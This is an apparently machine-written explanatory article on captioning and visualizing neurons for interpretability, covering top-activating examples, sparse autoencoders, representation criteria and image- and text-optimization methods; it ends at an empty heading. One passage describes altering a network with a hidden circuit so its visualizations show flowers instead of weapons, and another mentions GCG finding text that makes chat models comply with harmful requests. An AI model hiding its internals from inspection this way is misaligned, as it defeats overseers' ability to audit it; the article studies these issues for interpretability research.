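# Language-model captions of neuron activations as evidence of concepts in neural networks

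## Neurons, activations and encoded concepts

Neuron captioning is a technique in interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks. Researchers pick a neuron, one small component of a network, and collect or generate the images or texts to which it responds most strongly. A language model then writes a caption, also called an "explanation" or "description", that briefly states what those inputs have in common. OpenAI's *language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) argued for the technique on the grounds that a model's outputs may not show whether it relies on biased shortcuts or engages in deception. Accurate captions might let people find concepts inside a model that its outputs don't reveal.

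In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) searched a large body of chat logs and web pages for the passages that most strongly activated each neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. For one neuron, one of these passages asks for a Python function from reinforcement learning, a type of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. Another lists the settings of Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, and a third describes a system that learns to steer a vehicle. The automatic caption for this neuron begins "Technical terms related to reinforcement learning", and a human annotator wrote a similar one. Choi and colleagues scored each caption by having another model, the simulator, predict the neuron's activations from the caption alone. The automatic caption scored 0.83 and the human one 0.74, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

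### Neurons and their top-activating examples

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers from the previous layer and produces a new list. A neuron produces one entry of the new list, and that entry is the neuron's activation for the given input. *Neuron Interpretation*, a set of course notes (Feucht and Bau, 2024), works through a toy example in which the previous layer supplies 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A neuron with the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 multiplies each number by the corresponding weight and adds the results, which gives 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. A last step, called ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the activation is 0.666. A neighbouring neuron with the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92 gets a sum of about −3.02, so its activation is 0. Only the first neuron is said to "fire".

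Llama's neurons are slightly more complicated. Each passes one weighted sum through a smooth curve and multiplies the result by a second weighted sum, so its activation can be positive or negative. Choi and colleagues therefore captioned positive and negative activations separately for all 458,752 of these neurons (14,336 in each of 32 layers). One neuron has its highest activations on passages about the eastern Sierra and east-coast breweries, and its lowest on passages about Portland and Puget Sound. In convolutional networks, the standard image models in much of this literature, "neuron" usually means a filter that slides across the image and produces one number per region.

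Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A neuron has a separate activation at every token, and the value depends on that token and everything before it. Ranking whole passages therefore takes a rule, and Choi and colleagues ranked each passage by its largest single activation. With invented numbers for a neuron like the one above:

| Passage | Activation at each token | Largest |
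|---|---|---|
| the agent learned a policy | 0.1, 1.2, 2.0, 0.1, 6.3 | 6.3 |
| reward and value and reward | 3.8, 1.0, 3.5, 1.1, 3.9 | 3.9 |
| insurance policy renewal | 0.0, 2.9, 0.2 | 2.9 |
| bread rises overnight | 0.0, 0.1, 0.0 | 0.1 |

The passage about the agent ranks first, even though the one about rewards has the higher average (2.66 against 1.94). Suppose the captioning model sees only the two highest-ranked passages, the neuron's top-activating examples. It will write something about reinforcement learning, because neither passage shows that the neuron also responds to insurance. Real selections leave out far more. Choi and colleagues showed their captioning model 10 to 20 passages out of millions, and they acknowledge that the behaviour they wanted to understand sometimes depended on activations below that top range.

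### Polysemantic neurons and sparse autoencoders

A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, trace the interest in single neurons to the neuroscience doctrine that the neuron is the basic unit of the nervous system, and report that researchers have since found polysemantic neurons in both artificial and biological networks. The usual explanation is superposition. According to Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a model fits in a vast number of concepts by encoding each one as a combination of neurons, so any single neuron takes part in many. But inputs that seem unrelated may still share a simple pattern. The top passages for one Llama neuron include a notice to shareholders, a software bug report, some Russian about datasets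 and an Italian sentence about black holes. The best of five sampled captions, with a score of 0.86, lists word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB". None of the other four scored above 0.28. Researchers disagree about how many neurons have such a simple description.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to get around polysemanticity. It reads a list of activations **x** from one place in the model and computes a longer list **f** = g(W(**x** − **b**) + **c**), where training sets W, **b** and **c**, and g is a function such as ReLU. It then rebuilds **x** from **f** as a weighted sum of directions, one for each entry of **f**. Training favours accurate rebuilding with only a few entries of **f** above zero. Each direction is an SAE feature, and its entry in **f** is its activation, so researchers can rank inputs by that activation, caption the feature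 and score the caption as they would for a neuron. According to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), captioning one public collection of SAEs, for two fairly small Google models, would mean explaining tens of millions of features.

An SAE's reconstruction is never perfect, so its features belong to an approximation of the model, whereas neurons are part of the model itself. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat this as an advantage of neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They also found that, on a test of subject–verb agreement, a couple of hundred neurons accounted for Llama's behaviour about as well as a similarly small set of SAE features. Results about captions come from both neurons and SAE features.

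### Encoded, used, expressed

For Feldhus and Kopf, a concept describes, in terms that people can follow, some regularity that a model has learned to represent. Most of the difficulty sits in the word "represent". A caption that reads "reinforcement learning" could support any of these claims:

- The concept is *encoded*: the neuron's activation carries information about it. Somebody who saw only the activations could tell, better than by chance, which passages concern reinforcement learning.
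- The concept is *used*: later parts of the network draw on that information, and would compute something else without it.
- The concept is *expressed*: it appears in the model's output.

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives an example of something that encodes information that plays no further part. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and about the type of ink at the factory that printed it. Someone who navigates by the map uses only the information about the streets.

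A neuron could have an accurate caption and still have no effect on the model's behavior. If every later layer multiplied its activation by zero, the neuron might still fire on all passages about reinforcement learning and on nothing else. An accurate caption would score close to 1, yet removing the neuron would not change the model's behavior. Few real neurons are likely to be cut off so completely, but the simulator only predicts activations, so its score does not depend on whether later layers use the neuron.

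A model can also use a concept without expressing it. Arora and colleagues asked Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which is Austin. Their method identified 257 neurons that contributed noticeably to the answer, and from these they chose by hand 23 with meaningful captions, including a small group for Texas. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model still named state capitals, but those of other states. So the model relied on the concept of Texas to reach an answer that doesn't contain the word. Choosing the neurons by hand probably makes the chain of steps look cleaner than it is, but it doesn't explain the effect of suppressing the Texas group.

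The concept in the caption may also differ from the one the network uses. Arora and colleagues used 10,000 addition problems to look for neurons whose contribution to the answer depended on the answer's last digit. One neuron tracked sums ending in 7, but its caption was about years in discussions of American presidents. The caption's two sample years, 2017 and 1797, both end in 7, which is easy to miss without already knowing to look for it.

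### When an internal state is a representation

Machine-learning researchers often call any internal activation a "representation". Philosophers of cognitive science have stricter requirements, which Harding (2023) turns into tests for language models in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. Harding's three criteria are building blocks for a theory rather than a strict definition. They apply to a pattern of activations across the many inputs of a task. An observer can't interpret a single activation of 6.3 without knowing the neuron's values on other inputs.

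**Information.** The activations must carry information about the property. The standard measure is mutual information, I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h), which is the uncertainty about the property Z minus the uncertainty that remains once the activation h is known. Suppose half of all passages concern reinforcement learning and a neuron fires on half of all passages. If 90% of the passages on which it fires concern the topic, against 10% of the rest, the uncertainty falls from 1 bit to about 0.47, so the neuron carries about 0.53 bits of information about the topic. Harding tests this criterion with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the property from the activations, which must succeed on inputs outside its training data. Scoring a caption by how well it predicts activations, or by how the neuron responds to new inputs written to fit it, also provides evidence on this criterion.

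This standard is weaker than the one a caption seems to imply. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) takes a caption to mean that the neuron fires on all and only the texts that refer to the concept. The neuron in the example carries plenty of information about reinforcement learning, but it fires on some texts that don't refer to reinforcement learning and doesn't fire on some that do.

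The system must **use** the information to perform the task. Researchers test this by intervening on activations, either through ablation, which sets an activation to zero or to its average, or through steering, which raises or lowers it. Harding adds that the intervention should remove information about the property while leaving information about other properties alone, and that the output should get worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children", and the hypothesis is that it tracks whether the subject is singular. After a successful ablation, it should give "is" and "are" similar probabilities. If it gives "was" a high probability instead, the intervention has disturbed something else.

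One result from Arora and colleagues is roughly the kind of evidence needed. They steered a single neuron, whose caption concerns the word "is" in statements about state capitals, across 50 questions like the Dallas one. In most of them, they could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for instance from Austin to Texas. The new answer is still relevant to the question but stops one step short of the capital. Harding's condition about other properties is hard to meet with a polysemantic neuron, because setting its activation to zero removes everything the neuron carries at once.

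For a network's internal state to represent something, it must also be able to misrepresent it. Harding imagines that BERT, an older language model, wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher attributes the error to the model representing "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the researcher would shift the activations towards "noun", keep everything else fixed, and check whether the classification improves.

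Yetman accepts criteria similar to the first two but rejects this one, in which Harding wants misrepresentation to explain a system's failures. Success and failure depend on how a system uses a representation as well as on the representation's accuracy. A traveller with an accurate map and a reversed compass will reliably get lost, while a driver whose map is accurate only about the highways will do fine by staying on them.

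The point seems right about explanation, but the criterion is still useful for captions because applying it requires deciding what the neuron is supposed to represent. In the table above, the neuron reaches 2.9 on "insurance policy renewal". That activation is a mistake if the neuron represents reinforcement learning, and lowering it should then help the model continue the passage, but it is not a mistake if the neuron represents the word "policy". The passage with the highest activation, "the agent learned a policy", fits both captions, while the one about rewards fits only the caption about reinforcement learning.

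None of these criteria requires the concept to be expressed, which is a matter of examining what the model outputs.

### From fixed labels to free text

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first widely known system for labelling neurons automatically. It chose labels from a fixed list of about 1,200 concepts: objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. It assembled images in which people had marked, mostly pixel by pixel, where each concept appeared. For every neuron in an image network, it found the activation level that the neuron exceeded in only 0.5% of image locations, and marked the regions above that level. The score for a neuron and a concept was the area their regions shared divided by the total area they covered, with both areas summed over the dataset. A neuron that scored above 0.04 counted as a detector for the concept.

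That threshold is low. If a neuron's regions and the regions labelled "lamp" each covered 200 pixels, an overlap of 16 pixels would be enough (16/384 ≈ 0.042). *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that the threshold is too low, and adds that even the best published examples reach only about 0.30. These scores are still much higher than chance, since two unrelated sets of regions, each covering 0.5% of the images, would score around 0.0025. Bau and colleagues also had people check the labels. In the last convolutional layer of one network, among neurons that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human ones. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%.

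They then compared single neurons with random directions by replacing the 256 neurons of a layer with random mixtures of them that lost no information. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, so neurons match nameable concepts far better than random directions do. The test doesn't show whether directions found by training, such as SAE features, would do better still.

In Harding's terms, the overlap score is evidence only about information. It does not show whether removing the neuron would impair the network, an objection also made in the 2023 critique. Later work from Bau's group partly addressed this. Feucht and Bau recount that removing a single "snow" neuron from a scene classifier cut its accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10%.

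Bau and colleagues acknowledged another limit of the fixed list. A neuron that detects something missing from the list gets a poor score, even if it detects that thing reliably. Free-text captions remove this limit because they can name anything the captioning model has words for. In 2022, Evan Hernandez and colleagues' system MILAN wrote such captions for neurons in vision models, and in 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to caption all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, a much older language model. But a free-text caption may still not identify the neuron's role. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It could mark that the next word needs a capital letter or keep count of sentences, and the same caption would fit either role.

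## Generating images that drive a neuron

Feature visualization, also known as activation maximization, generates a new image to activate a chosen neuron, whereas ranking a dataset can only find images already in it. The method starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels slightly to raise the neuron's activation. A captioning model can then describe the result as it would a top-activating image from the dataset.

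### Gradient ascent on pixels

Write a(x) for the neuron's activation on image x. The program looks for the image

x̂ = arg maxₓ [a(x) − λR(x)]

where R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Nobody can solve this exactly for a real network, so the program climbs towards a local maximum by repeating the update

x ← x + η · ∂/∂x [a(x) − λR(x)]

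where η is the step size. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, compare this to ordinary training, which also follows gradients. Training changes the network's weights, whereas feature visualization freezes the weights and changes the input.

For example, the neuron in the previous section with the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 has an activation of 0.666 on the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Its gradient with respect to the inputs is its list of weights, so one step with η = 0.1 and no penalty changes the inputs to 0.234, 0.398 and 0.701 and raises the activation to about 0.780. For a neuron deep inside a network, backpropagation (the algorithm that computes gradients in training) computes the gradient with respect to every pixel.

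Without a penalty, this procedure produces images that look like static. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose that each is between 0 and 1, and that a neuron's weights are all either 0.01 or −0.01, with no visible pattern. Moving every number by 0.01 in the direction of its weight raises the activation by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 15, though the change to any one pixel is too small to notice. A huge number of such combinations of small changes can raise activations in a network, and few of them form a recognizable image.

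The static is also "high-frequency", meaning it changes sharply from one pixel to the next. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, trace part of this to layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring values, which leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. They don't claim to fully understand the effect, but they connect it to adversarial examples, images with tiny alterations that make a classifier give the wrong answer. With enough steps, some of what the neuron normally detects tends to appear, buried in the noise.

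### Penalties and random transformations

One common penalty is total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, which is high for static and low for a clear sky. Blurring the image slightly after every step works similarly. Both methods also suppress edges, because edges are as abrupt as noise, even though many neurons detect them.

Random transformations reduce this problem. Before each step, Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again. The image then has to activate the neuron on average over many small changes. This favors shapes such as a dog's ear, which stay recognizable when moved a few pixels, over patterns of static, which tend to work only when their pixels line up with particular weights.

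Olah and colleagues also had the program adjust waves instead of pixels. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, from broad bands of light and dark to very fine stripes, and they rescaled these so that broad and fine waves carried equal energy. This doesn't change which images are best, but it changes the path the ascent takes, and in practice the images along that path contain less noise. They could not tell whether the change only speeds up the ascent or also leads it to different images.

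Even a clean image may show only part of what a neuron responds to. One of their images appeared to show the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When they generated several images together, with a reward for differences between them, some had no eyes, but all had the texture of fur. Dataset examples supported this reading, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Anyone who had captioned only the first image would probably have written "dog heads". For another neuron, the varied images showed cats, foxes and cars, so that neuron looks polysemantic.

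### Searching the inputs of an image generator

A stronger way to keep images natural is to let another network draw them. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator G, a network that turns a list of numbers y into a realistic picture. They searched for the list whose picture activates the neuron most:

ŷ = arg max_y [a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖]

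Here ‖y‖ is the length of y as a vector, and λ was only 0.005. They also kept each entry of y within a range based on its values for real photographs. The search can now find only pictures that the generator can produce, which rules out most static.

The results look far more like photographs, but some of what they contain may come from the generator. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues trained three new networks, each on 1,000 ordinary classes of photographs and 1,000 altered ones. For one network they cut the altered photographs into quarters and shuffled the pieces, for another they swapped the colour channels, and for the last they blurred them. The same generator produced jumbled, miscoloured or blurry objects for the altered classes, and mostly normal ones for the rest. So the generator does not impose normal layout, colour or sharpness on every image.

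This experiment used class outputs, for which the researchers knew roughly what the image should show. For hidden neurons, they compared the generated images with labels that people had given to the most activating regions of real photographs, and the two generally matched. However, the generator drew faces badly, and its images were worse for networks whose design differed from that of the network used to train it. An unclear image may therefore result from a poor match between the generator and the network, and be weak evidence about the neuron.

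### Fixing the magnitudes and optimizing the phase

MACO, short for magnitude-constrained optimization, keeps images natural without a generator. Fel, Boissin and colleagues developed it in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) because the 2017 recipe fails on newer, deeper networks. When they applied that recipe to a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches, the resulting images had much more energy at high spatial frequencies (fine detail) than photographs do.

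Each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which fixes where its peaks fall. MACO sets all the magnitudes to their averages over a large set of photographs and optimizes only the phases:

φ̂ = arg max_φ E_τ[a(τ(F⁻¹(r·e^{iφ})))]

In this formula, r holds the fixed magnitudes and φ the phases, F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image, and E_τ averages over random transformations τ. People recognize objects mainly by phase, so fixing the magnitudes leaves most of the recognizable content free to vary. It also removes the need to choose λ, and MACO works with only two transformations, random crops and added noise.

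To test whether other classifiers could recognize the images, Fel and colleagues made images for the class outputs of ResNetV2, a convolutional network, and showed them to an older network called VGG16. VGG16 picked the intended class for 90% of the MACO images and 20% of those made with the 2017 recipe. When the images were made for a transformer instead, the figures were 64% and 30%. The crops and noise made MACO's images look more natural but lowered the transformer's average class output from 11.7 to about 5. Fel and colleagues also warn that a model may rely on patterns that images with natural magnitudes can't show.

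These scores are all for class outputs. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, used MACO on hidden neurons. They generated one image for the six neurons that contributed most to a classifier's decision about a photograph, then checked whether the classifier gave the new image the same class. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, did so 92% of the time, but a vision transformer did so only 11% of the time. Using SAE features instead of neurons raised agreement to 99% for the transformer but lowered it to 83% for ResNet-50. For transformers, an image that looks natural may therefore still leave out most of what the neurons contribute.

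### Diffusion models and DEXTER

Diffusion models, which are behind many text-to-image tools, start from noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears, usually guided by a text prompt. An earlier system called DiffExplainer searched for a prompt made of numbers that correspond to no words. DEXTER, which Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, describe, searches for actual words. It works as follows:

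1. DEXTER starts with an incomplete sentence. The longer version reads "a picture of a" and has six gaps, joined by "with" and "and". In front of the sentence it places a learnable prompt, a list of 768 numbers. Nothing else in the system changes during the search.
2. BERT, the older language model mentioned in the previous section, reads the prompt and the sentence and scores the 30,522 entries in its vocabulary for each gap. DEXTER selects one word per gap, using a technique called Gumbel-softmax that makes a definite choice but still lets gradients pass through. The word must also exist in the vocabulary of the diffusion model's text encoder.
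3. Stable Diffusion, a frozen diffusion model, makes an image from the completed sentence.
4. The network under study processes the image, and DEXTER reads the activation n of the target neuron. For a hidden neuron the loss is −n, so a higher activation means a lower loss. For a class output, n is the probability of that class and the loss is −log n, which falls from 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 to 0.11 at 0.9.
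5. Gradients pass back through the network, the diffusion model and BERT to the 768 numbers, which change so as to lower the loss. The cycle then repeats from step 2.

The gradient passes through so many stages that it becomes too weak to guide the search well. DEXTER therefore stores the word with the lowest average loss so far for each gap, and adds a second loss that pushes BERT towards predicting this word. In one search for the class "patio", the stored word went from "head" and "book" through "house" and "courtyard" to "terrace" and finally "patio". A search takes about ten minutes per class.

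To write a report on a class, DEXTER collects 50 generated images that the classifier assigns to that class. GPT-4o mini writes a one-sentence caption for each image. A second instance of the same model receives the captions, but not the images, and reports which attributes the classifier seems to rely on and whether they suggest a bias in its training data.

Carnemolla and colleagues tested the prompts on 30 classes of photographs. For 15 of these classes, human annotators had judged the classifier's five main features to be core, meaning that they belonged to the object itself. For the other 15, they had judged all five to be spurious, such as features of the background. The score is the number of images, out of 100 per prompt, that the classifier assigned to the intended class:

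| Source of the prompt | Core classes | Spurious classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEXTER | 87.9 | 63.0 | 75.4 |
| Class name only | 86.4 | 43.1 | 64.7 |
| Description by ChatGPT | 78.5 | 41.2 | 59.9 |
| DiffExplainer | 47.7 | 33.2 | 39.8 |

Nearly all of DEXTER's lead over the plain class name comes from the spurious classes. That makes sense, because a classifier that recognizes snorkels partly by their surroundings will respond better to a prompt that mentions them. The second loss matters a great deal, since DEXTER's six-gap prompts scored only 11.8 without it.

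None of these scores measures the activation of a hidden neuron. For hidden neurons, the evidence is example pictures and a study in which 100 participants compared generated images with the regions of real photographs that had activated the neuron. Participants more often found a similarity of meaning or context in DEXTER's images, and a similarity of shape, colour or texture in DiffExplainer's. This is consistent with DEXTER's search through words, since many textures have no common name. The evidence for DEXTER is therefore much stronger for class outputs than for the hidden neurons that most captions describe.

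Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that any search through prompts has this weakness, because some features don't correspond to anything a prompt can express. Their method, EnergyDPS, drops the prompt. If p(x) is the probability of an image under the diffusion model and s(x) is the activation, they aim to draw images from

q(x) ∝ p(x)·e^{βs(x)}

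With β = 0.5, the likelihood of an image with an activation of 6, relative to one with an activation of 2, increases by a factor of about 7.4. At each denoising step, the program predicts the finished image, computes how to raise its activation, and nudges the image that way. This produces varied, natural-looking images that activate the feature, instead of a single extreme one.

They tried this on 100 features from a variant of an SAE trained on DINOv3, a recent vision model, and tuned the methods to reach similar activations. Four people rated how clearly each set of images conveyed a shared concept, from 1 to 4, without knowing which method had made it. EnergyDPS averaged 2.92, DiffExplainer 1.95 and MACO 1.92. Zhou and colleagues did not test DEXTER, but their argument applies to it at least as strongly because it limits the prompt to words. The raters also didn't score natural photographs,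 which would have been a more demanding comparison.

### What generated images add to dataset examples

Generated images can separate things that usually occur together. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires on a photograph of a lawn mower on grass. We can't tell from the photograph whether the grass affects the neuron. If the program builds an image from nothing and includes grass, the grass probably raises the activation.

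The strength of this inference depends on how the program keeps its images natural. An image optimized with only weak penalties should contain grass only if grass helps activate the neuron. A generator or diffusion model has been trained on many photographs of lawn mowers, and may add grass simply because it usually appears with them. Nguyen and colleagues' experiment with altered photographs ruled out a similar effect for layout, colour and sharpness, but did not test objects that tend to appear together. So the methods that make the most readable images lose some of the advantage over photographs.

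Generating images also works when the model's training data is unknown, and it can produce combinations that no collected photograph contains. For instance, researchers can generate an image meant to activate two neurons at once to see how they interact.

The main risk is that the program generates an image unlike any the network would receive in practice. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) optimized images for the face region of a model that predicts human brain activity. These images activated the modelled region about four times as strongly as a natural photograph of a face. Bladon and Bent call them "super-stimuli" and doubt that they are typical of the region's preferred stimuli. Maximizing activation also reveals little about what causes moderate activations, whereas dataset examples can cover the whole range.

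### Whether people can predict a neuron from its images

If generated images explain a neuron, people who have seen them should be better at predicting its activation on new images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this on channels in the hidden layers of Inception V1, the convolutional network that Olah and colleagues had studied. A channel's activation here is one filter's response averaged over the whole image. Participants saw some images that activated a channel strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They chose correctly 82% of the time after seeing generated images made with the 2017 recipe and 92% of the time after seeing natural photographs, compared with 50% for guessing.

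Participants also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with natural photographs. When they saw only a single activating image, accuracy fell to 65% for generated images and 73% for photographs. Experts in neural networks did no better than other people, and photographs still led to higher accuracy when the channels were chosen for their especially clear visualizations.

However, this task may favour photographs. The correct answer was a top-activating photograph, so participants could look for a general resemblance to the other top-activating photographs without knowing which part of them activated the neuron. Generated images should have an advantage in tasks that require identifying the cause of the activation.

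Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task for that case. They made two versions of a strongly activating photograph, each with a square patch covered in a different place. Participants had to choose the version that still activated the channel more, which requires some idea of what the channel responds to. Participants recruited online were about 68% accurate when shown generated images as examples, and between 66% and 67% accurate when shown photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred outside the most important patch. Those who saw no examples still reached 60%, perhaps because they could often guess that covering the main object would lower the activation more. Generated images therefore gave no clear advantage, even on the kind of task where they should help most.

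Both experiments in which photographs did better used images from the 2017 recipe, so their results may not hold for newer methods. Fel and colleagues ran a similar covering task with 174 participants and three networks. Participants who saw MACO images made significantly better predictions than those who saw images from the 2017 recipe, which gave no significant improvement over seeing no images. But the study tested only class outputs, and it had no group that saw natural photographs, so it doesn't show whether MACO images would help more than photographs.

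### Networks that produce misleading visualizations

Researchers have also altered networks so that their visualizations show something unrelated to their normal behaviour. This is possible because optimized images are usually easy to tell apart from photographs. Suppose a neuron detects weapons, and somebody adds a small circuit that recognizes whether the input is a photograph. For photographs, the circuit passes on the neuron's usual activation. For anything else, including the random noise from which the optimization starts, it passes on the output of a flower detector. The network treats photographs exactly as before, but gradient ascent on this neuron now produces images of flowers, so a caption based on those images would read "flowers".

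Researchers have found that unaltered networks also process optimized images very differently from photographs. An optimized image can therefore reach the same high activation by a route that photographs rarely take, without anybody having planned it. The worry therefore extends beyond deliberate tampering, though critics can fairly object that ordinary training has no reason to build this specific switch.

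Generating more natural images is a partial defence. A circuit trained to detect the static in images from older methods might classify a diffusion model's output as a photograph, but whoever built the circuit could train it on those images too. Comparing the visualizations with real photographs is harder to get around. In the example, the photographs that activate the neuron most would show weapons, if the dataset contained any. Even if it didn't, photographs of flowers would not activate the neuron, which would show that the caption "flowers" was wrong.

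## Generating text that drives a neuron

Feature visualization changes an image in small steps, but text can't be changed this gradually. A pixel can shift slowly from green to red, but Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) point out in *What does BERT dream of?* that nothing meaningful lies between the words "green" and "red".

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and a program can run gradient ascent on those numbers, but the result is rarely the embedding of a real token. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with "green" at (1, 0) and "red" at (0, 1). The ascent might end at (0.8, 0.9), where the neuron's activation is high. The nearest word is "red", but the neuron may hardly respond to it. In *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) found that the average cosine similarity between an optimized vector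 and the nearest word's embedding in a small model was 0.24, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

### Early attempts

Poerner and colleagues had more success when they optimized the choice of token instead of the embedding. A token can be written as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 for that token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. Multiplying this vector by the embedding table gives the token's embedding. If the program allows mixtures, such as 0.6 of "green" and 0.4 of "red", it can adjust the proportions gradually.

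The mixture must still end up as one token. Poerner and colleagues used Gumbel-softmax, which DEXTER also uses to choose words for its image prompts. This technique adds random noise to the logarithms of the proportions, divides by a temperature τ, and converts the results back into proportions that sum to 1. Without the noise, a mixture of 0.6 and 0.4 stays the same at τ = 1 but becomes about 0.98 and 0.02 at τ = 0.1. The program lowers τ slowly so that it can try different mixtures before settling on a token.

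The test model was Imaginet, which learned from about 566,000 image captions. One half predicts the next word, and the other predicts the visual features of the scene. The optimized five-word texts activated neurons more strongly than the best five-word sequences in the captions, but they were odd. For an output neuron that predicts the word "race", the best sequence from the captions was "finish line at a horse", with an activation of 9.45. The optimized text, "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they", reached 13.32. It is barely readable, but unlike the caption sequence, it shows that the neuron responds to motorbikes as well as horses.

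Bäuerle and Wexler then tried Gumbel-softmax on BERT, a much more complex model, and got unpredictable results. They started each search from one of the ten sentences in a large corpus that most activated the neuron, but the search often ended at a lower activation than it started with. In one case, the best word for a position was "hands", but the program gave it little weight early on. By the end it could choose only among the fragments "pile", "gas" and "gles", none of which activated the neuron strongly. Another neuron responded strongly to "for" but not to words with similar embeddings, so the gradient did little to steer the search towards "for".

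*Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2023) uses a method called feature textualization, which optimizes an input vector without requiring it to be a word, then finds the words closest to it. For 924 of BERT's neurons, the optimized vectors produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.28 for the best single word for each neuron. The cosine similarity between an optimized vector and its closest word averaged 0.124, slightly below the 0.15 between "sofa" and "unit". For 99.7% of the neurons, the closest word was not the word that activated the neuron most.

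Baeumel and colleagues concluded that single neurons in BERT do not encode words, but they got better results with large groups. For each of 100 words, they selected the neurons that the word activated most, relative to each neuron's highest activation on any word, and optimized one vector for the whole group. With groups of 10 neurons, the word closest to the optimized vector was never the original one. With groups of 250, it was the original word 67% of the time. The procedure is somewhat circular, because the word determines which neurons are in the group, but that makes the failure with 10 neurons more striking.

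The evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion about single neurons. BERT never receives these vectors in normal use, so a neuron could respond to only one real word and still respond more strongly to a meaningless vector. Baeumel and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors may be adversarial, like the static that activates neurons in image models. They also optimized only one token at a time, so their results don't show whether a neuron encodes a phrase or a topic.

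### Estimating the effect of a token swap

Later methods build the prompt from real tokens and use the gradient only to suggest replacements. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced this idea as a way to find small changes that fool text classifiers. In one example, changing the last letter of "mood" to "P" made a classifier move a news item about Soweto from "World" to "Sci/Tech".

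Write f for the neuron's activation, and suppose that position j in the prompt holds token a. The estimated effect of replacing a with b is

Δf ≈ ∂f/∂x_j^(b) − ∂f/∂x_j^(a) = (e_b − e_a) · ∇f

where x_j is the one-hot vector at position j, e_a and e_b are the embeddings of the two tokens, and ∇f is the gradient with respect to the embedding at that position. One forward pass (running the model on the prompt) and one backward pass (computing the gradient) give the estimates for every token at every position. For a 12-token prompt and BERT's vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, there are 366,252 possible swaps, and testing them all would take a forward pass for each.

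The estimate assumes that the activation keeps changing at its current rate all the way from one embedding to the other. That holds for tiny steps, but swapping one token for another is a large step. Suppose each embedding has two numbers, u and v, and the activation is 3u − u² + v. The current token is at (0, 0), so the activation is 0 and the gradient is (3, 1).

| Replacement | Embedding | Estimated change | Actual change |
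|---|---|---|---|
| Token B | (3, 0) | 9 | 0 |
| Token C | (1, 1) | 4 | 3 |

The gradient only estimates the effect of swapping in a token, so it can favour a token that doesn't raise the neuron's activation. A program therefore needs to test the most promising candidates by running the model on them. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) did this to find prompts that draw out a model's knowledge. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used a similar procedure, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), to find text that makes chat models comply with harmful requests. GCG samples swaps from the tokens with the best estimates, tests each one with a forward pass and keeps the best.

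In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) measured how well the gradient estimates the effect of token swaps on SAE features. Among the 1,024 top-ranked tokens, higher-ranked swaps were hardly more likely to raise the activation. But the largest improvements came disproportionately from the highest ranks, so the gradient is still worth using. However, it badly underestimated many swaps that helped, mostly ones that inserted punctuation or formatting.

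### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

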